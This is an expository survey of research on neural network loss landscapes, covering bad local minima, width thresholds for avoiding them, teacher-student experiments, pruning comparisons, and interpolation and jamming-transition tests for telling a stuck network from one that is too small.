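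Escaping a saddle doesn't guarantee a good result either. Martinelli and colleagues trained a three-neuron network to a local minimum and split one neuron with μ = 1.5, so that the copies had output weights of opposite sign. They then moved the network slightly off the line in two opposite directions. Training ended at an ordinary minimum in one case and entered one of the long, almost flat channels described in the first section in the other.

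The channels run parallel to the lines of split points, but the two neurons in a channel are not exact copies. In the limit the pair computes

c·σ(w·x) + (v·x)·σ′(w·x)

for some number c and some vector v. The second term comes from the difference between two nearly identical neurons, which approximates a derivative. A single neuron can't produce this term, so a channel can lead to a lower loss than the narrow network could reach. The slope along the channel shrinks with the cube of the distance between the input weights.

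In some problems, such as the three-neuron teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues from the previous section, splitting provides no escape at any width. With only two inputs and no biases, S is zero along the neuron's own direction, so it has only one other eigenvalue and can't have both positive and negative ones. Zimmermann and colleagues also proved that, with two inputs and positive output weights, a student at a critical point has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons, which is six in this problem. At any width above six, their bad minima therefore contain several neurons that point the same way. The remaining eigenvalue of S can't be negative for those neurons, or they could lower the loss by moving apart.

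## Is there a width at which bad minima are guaranteed to disappear?

Students with two extra neurons almost never got stuck when trained on the orthogonal teachers. But that result depends on the teacher, and a thousand runs can't rule out rare bad minima. A guarantee would have to hold for every task and every starting point.

No, researchers have proved that bad local minima exist at every width. But if a single hidden layer has at least N neurons, where N is the number of training examples, every setting of the weights has a path to the lowest possible loss along which the loss never rises. Both results are correct because a bad minimum can be part of a flat region, and a path can cross that region to an edge where the loss starts to fall.

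### A path to a perfect fit

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of n neurons and is trained on N examples, where n is at least N. Each neuron's activity is the list of its N outputs, one per example. The network's outputs on the examples are the sum of these activities, each multiplied by its neuron's output weight.

Suppose N of the activities are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any N targets, some choice of output weights produces them exactly. With the input weights held fixed, the loss is a convex function of the output weights, so moving the output weights in a straight line to that choice lowers the loss to zero.

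If fewer than N activities are independent, at least one neuron is redundant, because its activity is a weighted sum of the others. We can move its output weight onto those neurons, in proportion to their weights in that sum, without changing the network's outputs. The redundant neuron's output weight is then zero, so its input weights no longer affect the loss. We change them until its activity is independent of the others, and repeat until N activities are independent.

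For example, the task from the first section has y = 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. With two ReLU neurons that each have input weight ½ and output weight 1, the network misses the example at x = −1, and gradient descent is stuck at a loss of 0.5. Both neurons have activity (½, 0) on the two examples, so one is redundant. Raising the first output weight to 2 while lowering the second to 0 keeps the loss at 0.5. The second neuron's input weight can then move from ½ to −1 without changing the loss, because its output weight is 0. Its activity is now (0, 1). Raising its output weight to 1 brings the loss down to zero.

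Gradient descent would not find this path, because the first two steps are level and the gradient there gives no reason to take them.

### Which networks have such a path?

Venturi and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer has no spurious valleys at width N, where N is the number of training examples, for any continuous activation function and any convex loss. Their theorem is more general and replaces N with what they call the upper intrinsic dimension, the number of linearly independent functions that single neurons can compute on the data. This number is at most N, and for some activation functions it stays small however many examples there are. With the activation z², a neuron computes a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. A network with 100 inputs has 5,050 such pairs, so 5,050 neurons are enough. For one output and the squared loss, Venturi and colleagues reduced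 this to 201.

For activation functions that are not polynomials, such as ReLU and the sigmoid, the intrinsic dimension is infinite when the inputs come from a continuous distribution, so the theorem gives no finite width for the population loss. Venturi and colleagues warned that the argument for N examples bypasses the properties of the network that matter for the population loss, which may be more relevant to how well the network generalizes.

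Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, extended the result to networks with several hidden layers. The landscape has no bad basins if the last hidden layer has at least N neurons and the training inputs all differ in at least one coordinate. A basin is a bounded set of points with equal loss, surrounded by points with strictly higher loss. The wide layer can come earlier if no later layer is wider than the one before it and the later activation functions never switch between increasing and decreasing, as with ReLU.

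Their proof first nudges the weights by an arbitrarily small amount to make the activities independent. This fails for some activation functions, such as z² with a single input, where every activity is a multiple of the list of squared inputs, however many neurons there are. Li and colleagues got around this by approximating any continuous activation with functions for which the nudge works, and showing that the absence of bad basins carries over to the original activation.

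### Almost every minimum

*The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) studies critical points instead of paths. As the previous section showed, at a critical point the average of r·σ(w·x) over the training examples is zero for each neuron, where r is the network's error on an example. The vector of errors on the N examples is therefore orthogonal to each neuron's vector of activities on them. If N neurons have linearly independent activity vectors, the errors must all be zero, so the network fits the data perfectly.

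"The Loss Surface of Deep and Wide Neural Networks" (Nguyen and Hein, 2017) proves that almost all local minima are global in deep networks where one hidden layer has more neurons than there are training examples and no later layer is wider than the one before it. The proof requires distinct training inputs and a smooth, strictly increasing activation function, like the sigmoid.

"Almost all" still allows for bad minima. The exceptions, weight settings with too few independent activities, have zero volume in weight space, but critical points usually do too, so every bad minimum could be an exception. Nguyen and Hein conjectured that none of the exceptions is a bad minimum.

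A similar argument can work with fewer neurons if the equations come from the input weights. Suppose a network has d inputs, one output and leaky ReLU neurons, whose slope is never zero. At a critical point where no example lies on a neuron's boundary, each neuron with a nonzero output weight gives d equations for the errors on the N training examples. If N of these equations are independent, all the errors are zero. For 60,000 images of 10×10 pixels, each neuron gives at most 100 equations, so this would take at least 600 neurons instead of 60,000.

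According to *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018), Soudry and Carmon (2016) proved that a local minimum is global for almost every combination of activation patterns in two consecutive, mildly wide layers. The exceptions include networks in which all neurons are active for the same examples, because the neurons' equations are then identical.

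Soudry and Hoffer (2017) compared the volume of the regions of weight space that contain bad minima with the volume of those that contain global minima. As the number of training examples grows, the bad regions become exponentially small relative to the global ones. This makes it plausible that training rarely ends in a bad region, but the probability that gradient descent ends in a region isn't proportional to the region's volume.

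### One neuron fewer than N

Li and colleagues also argued that the landscape changes at width N, because bad basins can exist in a network with N − 1 neurons. The first section described such a case with two examples, where a single ReLU neuron could not leave the region of negative input weights without increasing the loss, and this remains true if its output weight is adjustable. Adding a second neuron removes the problem because it can start with zero output and then learn to fit the example that the first one misses.

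Their own theorem shows that, for every N and any N distinct inputs on a line, some network with N − 1 neurons has a strict bad minimum. To construct it, they choose the weights first, then an activation function with suitable slopes and curvatures at the points that matter, and finally the targets. The theorem therefore describes the worst case, and most networks with N − 1 neurons may have no such minimum.

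The printed proof has a small gap: it shows that the constructed point is a strict local minimum but not that other weights give a lower loss. This is easy to fix by multiplying all the network's errors at the point by the same large enough number. The proof that the point is a strict local minimum still holds, and other weights then give a lower loss.

Li and colleagues multiply the errors by 100 in their worked example, which has one neuron a·σ(wx) with the Swish activation, σ(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), and three training examples. The inputs are 0.1, 2 and 3, and the targets are about −99.9, −1.2 and 6.5. There is a strict local minimum at a = w = 1 with a loss (sum of squared errors) of about 10,022. The loss is only about 44 at w = −12.8 and a = 359, so the minimum is bad. This network has N − 2 neurons, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test the threshold.

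### Bad minima at every width

Two ReLU neurons with biases can exactly fit three training examples with targets 0, 1 and 0 at x = −1, 0 and 1, using the function max(0, x + 1) − 2·max(0, x). The best straight-line fit to these examples is the constant 1/3, with a loss of 1/3.

A network of n ReLU neurons, each with input weight 0, bias 1 and output weight 1/(3n), outputs 1/3 everywhere, and every neuron is active for all three inputs. After any small enough change to the weights, all the neurons remain active, so the network still computes a straight line and its loss is at least 1/3. These weights are therefore a bad local minimum for every n ≥ 2, including widths far above N = 3.

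In *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks*, Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) proved that for ReLU-like activations and almost all practical datasets, a network with one hidden layer has infinitely many bad local minima. In *On the Omnipresence of Spurious Local Minima*, Christof and Kowalczyk (2022) extended this to any depth, a broad class of loss functions and infinitely many examples. Their theorem requires at least two neurons in each hidden layer, one output, and activation functions that are affine (straight-line) on some interval but are not polynomials. Whenever the target is not an affine function of the inputs, bad minima exist at the loss of the best affine fit.

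These points are clearly local minima, but it is harder to show that they are always bad. To do so, Christof and Kowalczyk used the universal approximation theorem, which says that sums of enough neurons can approximate any continuous function. One neuron per layer can compute the best affine fit, and a spare neuron can add a small amount of some other function. If no such addition lowered the loss, the error of the affine fit would be uncorrelated with every function a single neuron can compute. Then no sum of neurons could approximate that error, which contradicts the theorem.

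They also showed that if the activation is constant on some interval, as ReLU is for negative numbers, the bad minima at the loss of the best constant fit form a set whose dimension is at most one less than that of weight space. A ReLU network with 100 inputs, 25 hidden neurons and one output has 2,551 weights and biases, so this set has at least 2,550 dimensions. These minima are the dead layers from the first section, which random starts rarely produce when the layer is wide. Once a layer is dead, gradient descent can change only the final bias, which moves to the best constant.

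### Smooth activations

A ReLU network has these minima because its neurons are exactly linear in places, so smooth activations might avoid the problem. In 1995, Yu and Chen published a theorem that a network with one hidden layer of N sigmoid neurons has no bad local minima. Nguyen and Hein cited it as a starting point for their work.

For most smooth activation functions, no width guarantees that bad minima disappear. In *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, Ding, Li and Sun (2019) proved that bad minima can exist at any depth and width as long as the last hidden layer has at least two neurons. The activation only needs to have a nonzero value, slope and curvature at some point, as the sigmoid and softplus do.

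This can happen on the three-point dataset. Softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU that curves upward everywhere. If all output weights are positive, the network's output never curves downward as a function of x, while the targets 0, 1, 0 form a peak. Among all functions that never curve downward, the best fit to a peak is again the constant 1/3. So any softplus network with positive output weights that outputs 1/3 everywhere is a local minimum, because a small enough change leaves those weights positive.

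Ding and colleagues' theorem has conditions that limit how widely it applies in practice. With d inputs, it needs more than d²/2 + 3d/2 examples, which is 5,150 for 100 inputs. Large datasets usually meet this condition. The targets must also be chosen to suit the inputs, which is a more serious restriction. In the three-point example, changing the last target to 0.1 tilts the best straight line. Softplus neurons with positive output weights can match a tilted line only in the limit, as their biases grow without bound, so the minimum no longer exists at finite weights.

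For the sigmoid, Ding and colleagues removed this limitation in one setting. With a single input, more than five examples and at least N neurons, bad minima exist for a set of targets with positive volume, so small changes to the targets don't eliminate them.

The number of examples matters too. Ding and colleagues expected to prove that wide networks have no bad minima. They proved it for one or two examples, under mild conditions on the activation, but the proof failed at three examples and three neurons. They found the counterexamples while trying to work out why.

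### A flat region with an exit

The softplus minimum at loss 1/3 exists at widths above N = 3, where there are no spurious valleys, so a path must lead from it to zero loss without the loss rising. The path starts by lowering one neuron's output weight to zero while raising the others to keep the network's output at 1/3. The loss stays the same, but the weights are now at the edge of the flat region. Next, that neuron's input weight becomes nonzero, and then its output weight becomes slightly negative. This makes the network's output concave, closer to the shape of the peak, and the loss falls.

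Petzka and Sminchisescu call such a set a non-attracting region of local minima. They illustrate it with the function x²(1 − y²). The points with x = 0 and y between −1 and 1 are all local minima with value 0, but just beyond y = 1 the function is negative on both sides of the line x = 0. They used the neuron-splitting construction from the previous section to show that such regions exist in deep sigmoid networks of any width, which disproved Nguyen and Hein's conjecture.

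They also proved that if one layer has at least N neurons and no later layer is wider than the one before it, every bad local minimum belongs to a non-attracting region. The theorem holds for the squared loss and a class of activations that includes the sigmoid.

Gradient descent can still stop in such a region, since every point inside it is a local minimum. Petzka and Sminchisescu expect stochastic gradient descent to escape eventually because of its noise. In the three-point example, the network's errors are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, so the gradient is zero only on average and each single example still changes the weights. Such noise can't revive a dead ReLU layer, as the first section showed.

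Wide networks are also unlikely to start in the region. If each output weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, all n of them are positive with probability 1/2ⁿ.

### More data than neurons

A width of N protects against bad valleys only when N is finite and the layer grows with it. Venturi and colleagues proved that for any fixed width and any number M, some data distribution gives a ReLU, softplus or sigmoid network with at least two inputs a spurious valley whose lowest loss is M above the global minimum. Leaving the valley can also require the loss to rise by M. The valley has positive volume, so random starts have some chance of landing in it.

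The two theorems are compatible because the width needed to remove the bad valleys depends on the dataset. Such a width exists for every finite dataset, but no single width works for all datasets.

These are worst cases. For the more typical case of random starting weights, Venturi and colleagues also showed that there is usually a path along which the loss never rises and ends close to the lowest value any function could achieve. The result holds for networks with a single output, activations such as ReLU, and any data distribution with finite variance. With n neurons, the excess over that lowest value is roughly proportional to 1/n. Reducing the excess from 0.01 to 0.001, with a 99 percent chance of success, takes about 12 times as many neurons.

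The bound is pessimistic because the path changes only the output weights, while ordinary training also improves the random input weights. The formula has an unspecified constant, so it shows how the excess falls with width but doesn't give a specific number of neurons.

### A bad minimum that no width removes

The population loss averages over infinitely many inputs, so no finite layer can have as many neurons as there are inputs. For this loss, Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a three-neuron teacher for which bad minima persist at every student width of three or more. The teacher's neurons have output weights of 1 and point at 0, 150 and 240 degrees in the two-dimensional input plane. Generative AI did much of the work of finding the proofs, and the researchers checked them in Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically.

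The proof starts with a three-neuron student. Zimmermann and colleagues found an approximate minimum by computer and drew a small box around it. They showed that the loss curves upward in every direction throughout the box and that the gradient at the centre is tiny, so the box contains exactly one local minimum. Its loss is positive because the student's output has kinks in different places from the teacher's. For wider students, they split one of the three neurons into copies that point the same way and share its output weight. Such a point is still a minimum as long as every copy has a positive share, because the curvature matrix S from the previous section has the required sign.

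From four neurons upward, this minimum also has an exit. Zimmermann and colleagues' formulas contain a function F(u), which tells how the loss responds when a neuron in direction u gains a little output weight. If F(u) is negative, the loss falls. At the bad minimum F is zero in every student direction, and the loss equals

−(F(v₁) + F(v₂) + F(v₃)) / 4π,

where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the teacher's directions. Since the loss is positive, F must be negative for at least one teacher direction. A student with two copies of the same neuron can move all the output weight to one copy, turn the silent copy to that teacher direction and raise its output weight, and the loss falls. The first two moves are level.

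With exactly three neurons, none is a duplicate. The minimum is strict, except that rescaling a neuron's input and output weights against each other leaves the loss unchanged, so it is the bottom of a spurious valley. One extra neuron opens a way out, although the formula doesn't show that it leads to zero loss. Gradient descent still has no slope to follow along the flat parts of this path.

### Changing the architecture instead of the width

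Zimmermann and colleagues' direct linear connection from input to output, called a skip connection, removes these minima. Since max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2, the loss of a ReLU student without a skip has two parts. One part compares the |z|/2 terms of student and teacher. The other is

⅛·|(sum of student weights) − (sum of teacher weights)|²,

where each neuron contributes its direction times its output weight. The skip can make this second part zero whatever the neurons do. Only the |z|/2 terms are left, and they are the same for a neuron and its mirror image, so the wrong-way neurons that trapped students in the earlier experiments no longer cost anything.

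The theorem described earlier allows any number of inputs, but it requires the teacher's directions to lie in one plane and both networks to have no negative output weights. The plane condition excludes the orthogonal teachers of the earlier experiments, whose six or more neurons point in independent directions. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that this condition is unnecessary. Their weaker version for finite datasets covers only minima that have the lowest loss within a fixed distance, and how closely the data must resemble the normal distribution depends on that distance. None of these results shows that gradient descent reaches the perfect fit.

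### How large is N in practice?

The table compares the number of training examples with the widest layer of some networks.

| Data | Training examples | Widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2015 study | 60,000 | 500 |
| First example in Nguyen and Hein | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Second example in Nguyen and Hein | 1.1 million | 400,000 |
| ImageNet, VGG network | 1.2 million | 3 million |
| ImageNet, Inception network | 1.2 million | 1.3 million |

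Li and colleagues gave the ImageNet figures as evidence that the condition is close to practice. But VGG and Inception are convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and the count includes each position as a separate neuron. The theorems are for fully connected layers, where every neuron has its own weights. The widths in Nguyen and Hein's two examples are about a fifth and a third of N, and Nguyen and Hein conjectured but did not prove that their result extends to convolutional networks.

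The networks in the 2015 study were much further from width N. The widest would need 120 times as many neurons to reach it. With 100 inputs, such a layer would have six million input weights, or 100 for each training image. In Kerr Winter and Janssen's experiments, deep networks reached almost zero loss on MNIST with about 0.18 weights per image. So width N is enough to remove spurious valleys, but training usually succeeds at much smaller widths.

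### Infinitely wide networks

The theorems so far describe the landscape. Another group of results is about gradient descent itself, in networks whose width tends to infinity.

One approach describes a hidden layer by the distribution of its neurons' weights. The network's output is an average over this distribution, so mixing two distributions mixes their outputs, and the loss becomes a convex function of the distribution. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) showed that stochastic gradient descent in a very wide network closely follows an equation for how this distribution changes. Chizat and Bach (2018) proved that, under certain conditions, if the starting neurons cover all directions and training converges, it converges to a global minimum.

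Covering all directions matters for the same reason as the spare neuron in Zimmermann and colleagues' example. Whenever the loss is above its minimum, there is some direction in which a neuron would help, and an infinitely wide layer already has neurons there. A finite layer may have none, since with 100 inputs, fewer than one in 10³⁰ random directions lies within 30 degrees of a given direction. Real networks don't need this coverage because their neurons can change direction, but the proof relies on it and therefore doesn't give a realistic width.

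The other approach is the neural tangent kernel, introduced by Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler in 2018. In a very wide network with the usual random initialization, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data. For such small changes, the network's output is almost linear in the weights, so the squared loss is nearly bowl-shaped and gradient descent reaches the bottom.

This approach gives finite widths, but they are enormous. According to Ding and colleagues, the proofs available in 2019 needed at least on the order of N⁶ neurons for N training examples, which is a trillion for 100 examples and about 5 × 10²⁸ for the 60,000 images of MNIST. In this regime the weights barely move during training, so researchers call it "lazy training". Ding and colleagues cite numerical evidence that practical training works differently, so a proof that depends on lazy training may not explain why ordinary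 wide networks train well.

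## When a small network trains poorly, is it stuck or simply too small?

On real data, nobody knows the lowest loss a small network can reach, so its final loss doesn't show how much of the error comes from its size and how much from training. Researchers use indirect methods, such as training the same network many times or looking for a better network of the same size. Small problems with known answers show how each of these methods can mislead.

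### Many runs at one width

If runs at the same width end with different training losses, the worse runs stopped above the approximation error, as some of the 25-unit MNIST networks in the 2015 study did. But the best run may be stuck too, and we can't tell from the spread between runs.

The number of bad local minima can grow exponentially with a neuron's number of inputs. The one-input neuron in the first section ended at a global minimum with loss 0.125 or a bad one with loss 0.5, depending on the sign of its starting weight. Suppose a neuron has d inputs and two training examples for each input, one where that input is 1 and y = 1, and one where it is −1 and y = 0.5, with all other inputs 0. Each example then involves only one weight, so the loss is the sum of d separate copies of the one-input problem. Each copy has one global and one bad minimum, so the full loss has 2ᵈ minima, and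 only one is global.

With ten inputs, the lowest possible loss is 1.25. An average run gets half of its weights wrong and ends at about 3.1, and the best of 20 runs most likely ends at 2. With 1,000 inputs, runs differ in loss by only about 2 percent, but they all end at about 312, two and a half times the lowest possible loss of 125.

Two neurons could fit all the examples exactly, so by the split from the first section, 125 of the 312 is approximation error and the other 187 comes from bad minima. Auer, Herbster and Warmuth proved in 1996 that a single sigmoid neuron can also have a number of local minima that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

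### Students that are smaller than their teacher

Different runs can also reach the same bad result in larger networks. In *Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?*, Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues (2023) trained students with n neurons to imitate teachers with k neurons, where n is smaller than k. The teacher's neurons point at right angles to each other, as in the earlier experiments, but the activation is the S-shaped error function.

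Such a student can't copy the whole teacher. Each of its neurons can either copy one teacher neuron or imitate the sum of several, which the paper calls averaging. Şimşek and colleagues proved that every arrangement of this kind is a critical point. In the best one, n − 1 neurons each copy a teacher neuron and the last neuron averages the remaining m = k − n + 1. Its loss is

m/3 − (2m²/π)·arcsin(1/(2m)).

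This is 0 for m = 1, 0.023 for m = 2 and 0.072 for m = 5. Averaging works surprisingly well, since leaving out two teacher neurons would add 0.67 to the error. Şimşek and colleagues conjecture that no arrangement does better when the student is much smaller than the teacher. If they are right, the formula gives the exact approximation error for such students.

They then trained students from 20 random starts for each combination of sizes. The table shows where the runs ended for students of 8, 12 and 16 neurons. "Copying only" means each student neuron roughly copies a different teacher neuron and none averages.

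| Student width as a share of the teacher's | Where the 20 runs ended | Better solution known at that width? |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.46 | All at the best copy-and-average point | No |
| 0.46 to 0.6 | Some there, some at copying only | Yes, for the runs that only copy |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | All at copying only | Yes |
| Above about 0.75 | All at copying only | No |

The narrowest students are probably too small rather than stuck. Students in the third row are both too small and stuck. For a student with eight neurons, that row covers teachers with roughly 11 to 13 neurons. Someone who trained 20 such students would get nearly identical losses and might conclude that eight neurons could do no better, although a better solution exists. One way to find it is to choose the starting weights by hand. Şimşek and colleagues recommend starting very small students close to the copy-and-average solution.

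### Tiny data sets that trap narrow networks

Świrszcz and colleagues built data sets to trap small networks. Their hardest case was a network with two sigmoid neurons, which kept escaping the traps they designed. They succeeded by fixing the weights and moving the data points until the gradient vanished. On the resulting ten points, the network has a local minimum with a loss of 0.578 that classifies four points correctly, while other weights reach a loss of 0.382 and classify eight correctly.

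ReLU networks are easier to trap. In one example, the data are six points on a line in two groups, and a network with three neurons is large enough to fit them. The left group needs two of those neurons. If training has assigned two neurons to the right group and one to the left, each group gets the best fit that its neurons allow, and the network is stuck because no small change to the weights moves a neuron from one group to the other.

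Świrszcz and colleagues also measured how often training fails on a four-point, "flattened" version of XOR. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded.

| Hidden neurons | ReLU, gradient descent | ReLU, Adam | Sigmoid, gradient descent | Sigmoid, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 7% | 62% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 34% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 66% | 50% | 100% | 2% |
| 5 | 68% | 51% | 100% | 27% |
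| 6 | 69% | 61% | 100% | 17% |
| 7 | 86% | 69% | 100% | 58% |

With either activation, some two-neuron runs succeed, so two neurons are enough for this task and every failure in the table is a failure of training. Failures mostly become rarer as the network gets wider. These results clearly illustrate the popular claim about small networks, but the task has only four data points.

Whether a small network trains well depends on the optimiser as well as the width. With three sigmoid neurons, gradient descent always succeeded on the same loss landscape where Adam never did. The table doesn't show whether the failed runs had reached a minimum or were still moving slowly, but either way, switching to gradient descent would have shown that the network was large enough.

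### Is there a better network of the same size?

If a second network of the same size reaches a lower training loss, the first one ended above its approximation error. Pruning is one way to look for such a network. It removes the weights or neurons that seem to matter least from a large trained network, then usually trains the rest a little longer (fine-tuning). We can then compare the result with a network of the same shape trained from random weights.

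In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin removed weights from trained networks, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained again. These much sparser networks reached about the same test accuracy as the full network in about as many steps, and some learned faster and reached higher accuracy. Frankle and Carbin call them winning tickets and attribute their success to the combination of connections and starting weights. This suggests that small networks can do well but seldom start with suitable weights.

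However, a winning ticket is sparse, which is different from narrow. Removing 90 percent of the input weights from a layer with 100 inputs and 250 neurons leaves 2,500 weights, as many as a full layer of 25 neurons has. But the pruned layer may still have 250 neurons with about ten inputs each, so its success is little evidence of what 25 neurons can do.

Structured pruning is a closer match because it removes whole neurons, or whole filters in image networks, and leaves a narrower network. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (2018) found that, for every structured method it examined, fine-tuning the pruned network did no better than training a network of the same shape from scratch, and sometimes did worse. If narrow networks often got stuck, the weights kept from the large network should have helped.

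Later comparisons instead favored fine-tuning. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) found that fine-tuning does better when its learning-rate schedule is suitable, using the image networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 with filters removed according to the size of their weights. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) ran its own tests, in which fine-tuning generally won, by a clear margin on ImageNet. The survey also shows that published results still conflict.

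These comparisons give some evidence that narrow networks trained from scratch perform worse than they could, but they don't show that bad minima are the reason. The outcome changed with the training schedule, and the survey cites evidence that pruned networks need more steps to converge when they start from scratch, so slow training could explain much of the gap. The comparisons also measure test accuracy, not training loss. A pruned ResNet-34 still has millions of weights, so it is small only compared with the original.

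### The sudden jump to zero training loss

In *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, the physicists Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018) studied what happens at the size where a network first becomes able to fit all its training examples. They compared training to packing grains into a box. At low density, the grains fit without pressing on each other. Above a critical density they can't, and the pile becomes rigid, which physicists call jamming. The network's weights correspond to the positions of the grains, and each training example corresponds to a pair of grains that must not overlap.

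Their main loss counts an example only if the network's answer is not yet right by a set margin, so the loss is exactly zero once the network fits everything. They used the curvature of this loss to estimate when a network can get stuck above zero. The Hessian is the sum of two parts:

- Each unfitted example adds upward curvature in one direction.
- Each unfitted example also contributes the second derivatives of the network's output, multiplied by the size of the miss. In ReLU networks, about half the eigenvalues of this part are negative.

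At a local minimum, the upward curvature has to cancel the downward curvature. With W weights there are about W/2 downward directions, and each needs at least one unfitted example to cancel it. The kinks of the ReLU neurons block descent along 21 to 25 percent of all directions, so a minimum needs at least about W/4 unfitted examples. That number can't exceed the number of training examples, so by this argument a network with more than about four weights per training example can't get stuck at a minimum with positive loss.

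Yet the previous section described bad minima at every width. The argument doesn't exclude them because it rests on two assumptions, that the output responds to nearly all the weights and that the second part of the Hessian has many negative eigenvalues. A dead layer violates the first assumption. The minima at the best straight-line fit violate the second assumption, since the errors there are uncorrelated with every input and the second part of the Hessian is zero. Geiger and colleagues accept that very poor starting weights can still lead to a bad minimum. On the flattened XOR data, a ReLU network with seven neurons has 29 weights and biases for four examples, but gradient descent still failed in 14 percent of runs.

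In experiments, the change was abrupt. Geiger and colleagues trained networks of several depths, each with about 8,000 weights, on random inputs with random labels. With fewer than 2.8 examples per weight, training reached zero loss. With more than 2.9, the number of examples left unfitted was about three quarters of the number of weights. Between 2.8 and 2.9, the loss was still changing after ten million steps.

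A network therefore needed only about 0.35 weights per random example, far fewer than the limit of four. It needed even fewer to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and the gap between MNIST and random data seemed to grow with the number of images. Depth made little difference. The 25-unit networks of the 2015 study had about 0.05 weights per image, so their positive training loss is unsurprising.

Geiger and colleagues suggest that loss stays positive below the transition either because the network is too small to reach zero or because it is trapped in a local minimum. They lean toward the second explanation because the transition point depends somewhat on the optimiser, the batch size and the learning rate. If one training method needs 3,000 weights to fit all the examples and another needs 3,200, then at 3,100 weights all of the second method's loss is avoidable, because the first method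 reaches zero.

This reasoning works only in the narrow range between the two transition points, and Geiger and colleagues describe the dependence as mild. For much smaller networks, no method reaches zero, so the comparison is uninformative. The transition also moved to smaller networks when training ran longer, so part of the excess may come from slow training.

Test error is a poor guide to whether a network is stuck or too small. The same group, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), found in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* that as networks grow, test error first falls, then rises to a sharp peak at the transition and falls again. Stopping training early removes the peak. Without early stopping, a network just below the transition can get worse on new data as it grows, even though it fits the training data better.

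### The smooth fall of loss with size

Many networks train on so much data that they never come close to zero loss. For these, researchers fit scaling laws, usually power laws, that give the loss as a function of network size, data or computation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) counts them among the simple empirical laws on which a theory of deep learning could build. A smooth power law has no threshold size at which networks stop getting stuck.

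Approximation error alone can produce a smooth curve. In the undersized students, the loss of the best copy-and-average solution rises steadily by about 0.016 for each neuron removed, without any run getting stuck. But a smooth curve can also include a large excess over the approximation error. If the approximation error at width n were 2/n and every run ended 20 percent above it, the measured loss would be 2.4/n, which is the same power law with a different constant. The excess would change the curve's shape only if it varied with width at a different rate from the approximation error.

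### Straight paths from start to finish

In a 2014 paper, Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe looked directly for obstacles by computing the loss along the straight line between a network's weights before and after training. They did this for seven models that performed well on standard tasks. In most cases the loss fell smoothly all the way. One image network had a low barrier near the start. Another model had a second, worse minimum on the line, but training had gone around it.

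They concluded that these tasks are fairly easy to optimise. In the first version of the paper, Goodfellow and Vinyals called poor conditioning "the primary difficulty" in training neural networks; the final version adds noisy gradients. Both versions warn that all the models studied were successful and that very large networks are probably easier to fit.

Later work has weakened the test. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, confirmed the result on MNIST, but for larger networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the loss stayed high along most or all of the line and dropped only near the end. Barriers appeared when Frankle started the line from a point shortly after training began, in two networks as early as step 16 of 62,560.

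The shape of the loss curve along the line also depends on things that have little to do with difficulty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Plateau in Monotonic Linear Interpolation*, traced the long flat stretch to the biases of the last layer. In a four-layer network that started from very small weights, each layer's weights are at about half their final size halfway along the line. Their combined effect on the output is therefore about a sixteenth of its final value, while the last layer's biases are already at half of theirs. The biases dominate, so the network gives every input the same label, whether or not the task is hard.

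*What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?* (Vlaar and Frankle, 2021) examined the loss along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights. It varied the data, the starting weights and the training settings, and found that the shape of the loss along this line did not reliably indicate final test accuracy. Training on less data, for example, removed barriers but lowered accuracy. *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021) found that when the loss falls steadily along the line from a network's own starting point, it also falls steadily along lines from unrelated random starting points to the same trained weights. A steady fall is therefore weak evidence about the route that training took.

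Small networks can pass the test too. In *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026), networks with two hidden layers of 20 units learned to solve equations from physics, and the loss fell steadily along the line in all 60 runs. But training finds the correct solution in the settings used, so the result doesn't show how the loss changes along the line when a small network fails.

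The test has a more basic flaw when used to tell a stuck network from one that is too small. The loss can fall smoothly along a line that ends at a bad minimum. When the one-input neuron from the beginning of this section starts at w = −0.1, gradient descent takes it to w = −0.5. The loss falls steadily from 0.58 to 0.5 along the line between these two points, but the global minimum has a loss of 0.125.

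### Curvature at the starting point

Width can also help networks that are already large enough. *Overparametrization bends the landscape* (Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota, 2025) studies teacher and student networks whose neurons square their input. Once the student is as wide as its teacher, extra width can help only by making training easier or by reducing the amount of data needed.

They calculated the Hessian of the training loss at random starting weights, before any training. With few examples, it contains no information about the teacher. Above a certain number of examples per input, the direction with the lowest curvature begins to point partly toward the teacher's weights. Wider students generally reach this threshold with less data. For an extremely wide student, the threshold is

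M(a + 1)/2 examples per input,

where M is the number of teacher neurons and a is a positive constant in the loss that limits the influence of examples with very small outputs. With one teacher neuron and 1,000 inputs, this is 1,000 examples for a = 1 and close to 500 when a is nearly zero. No method can learn anything about the teacher from fewer than about 500.

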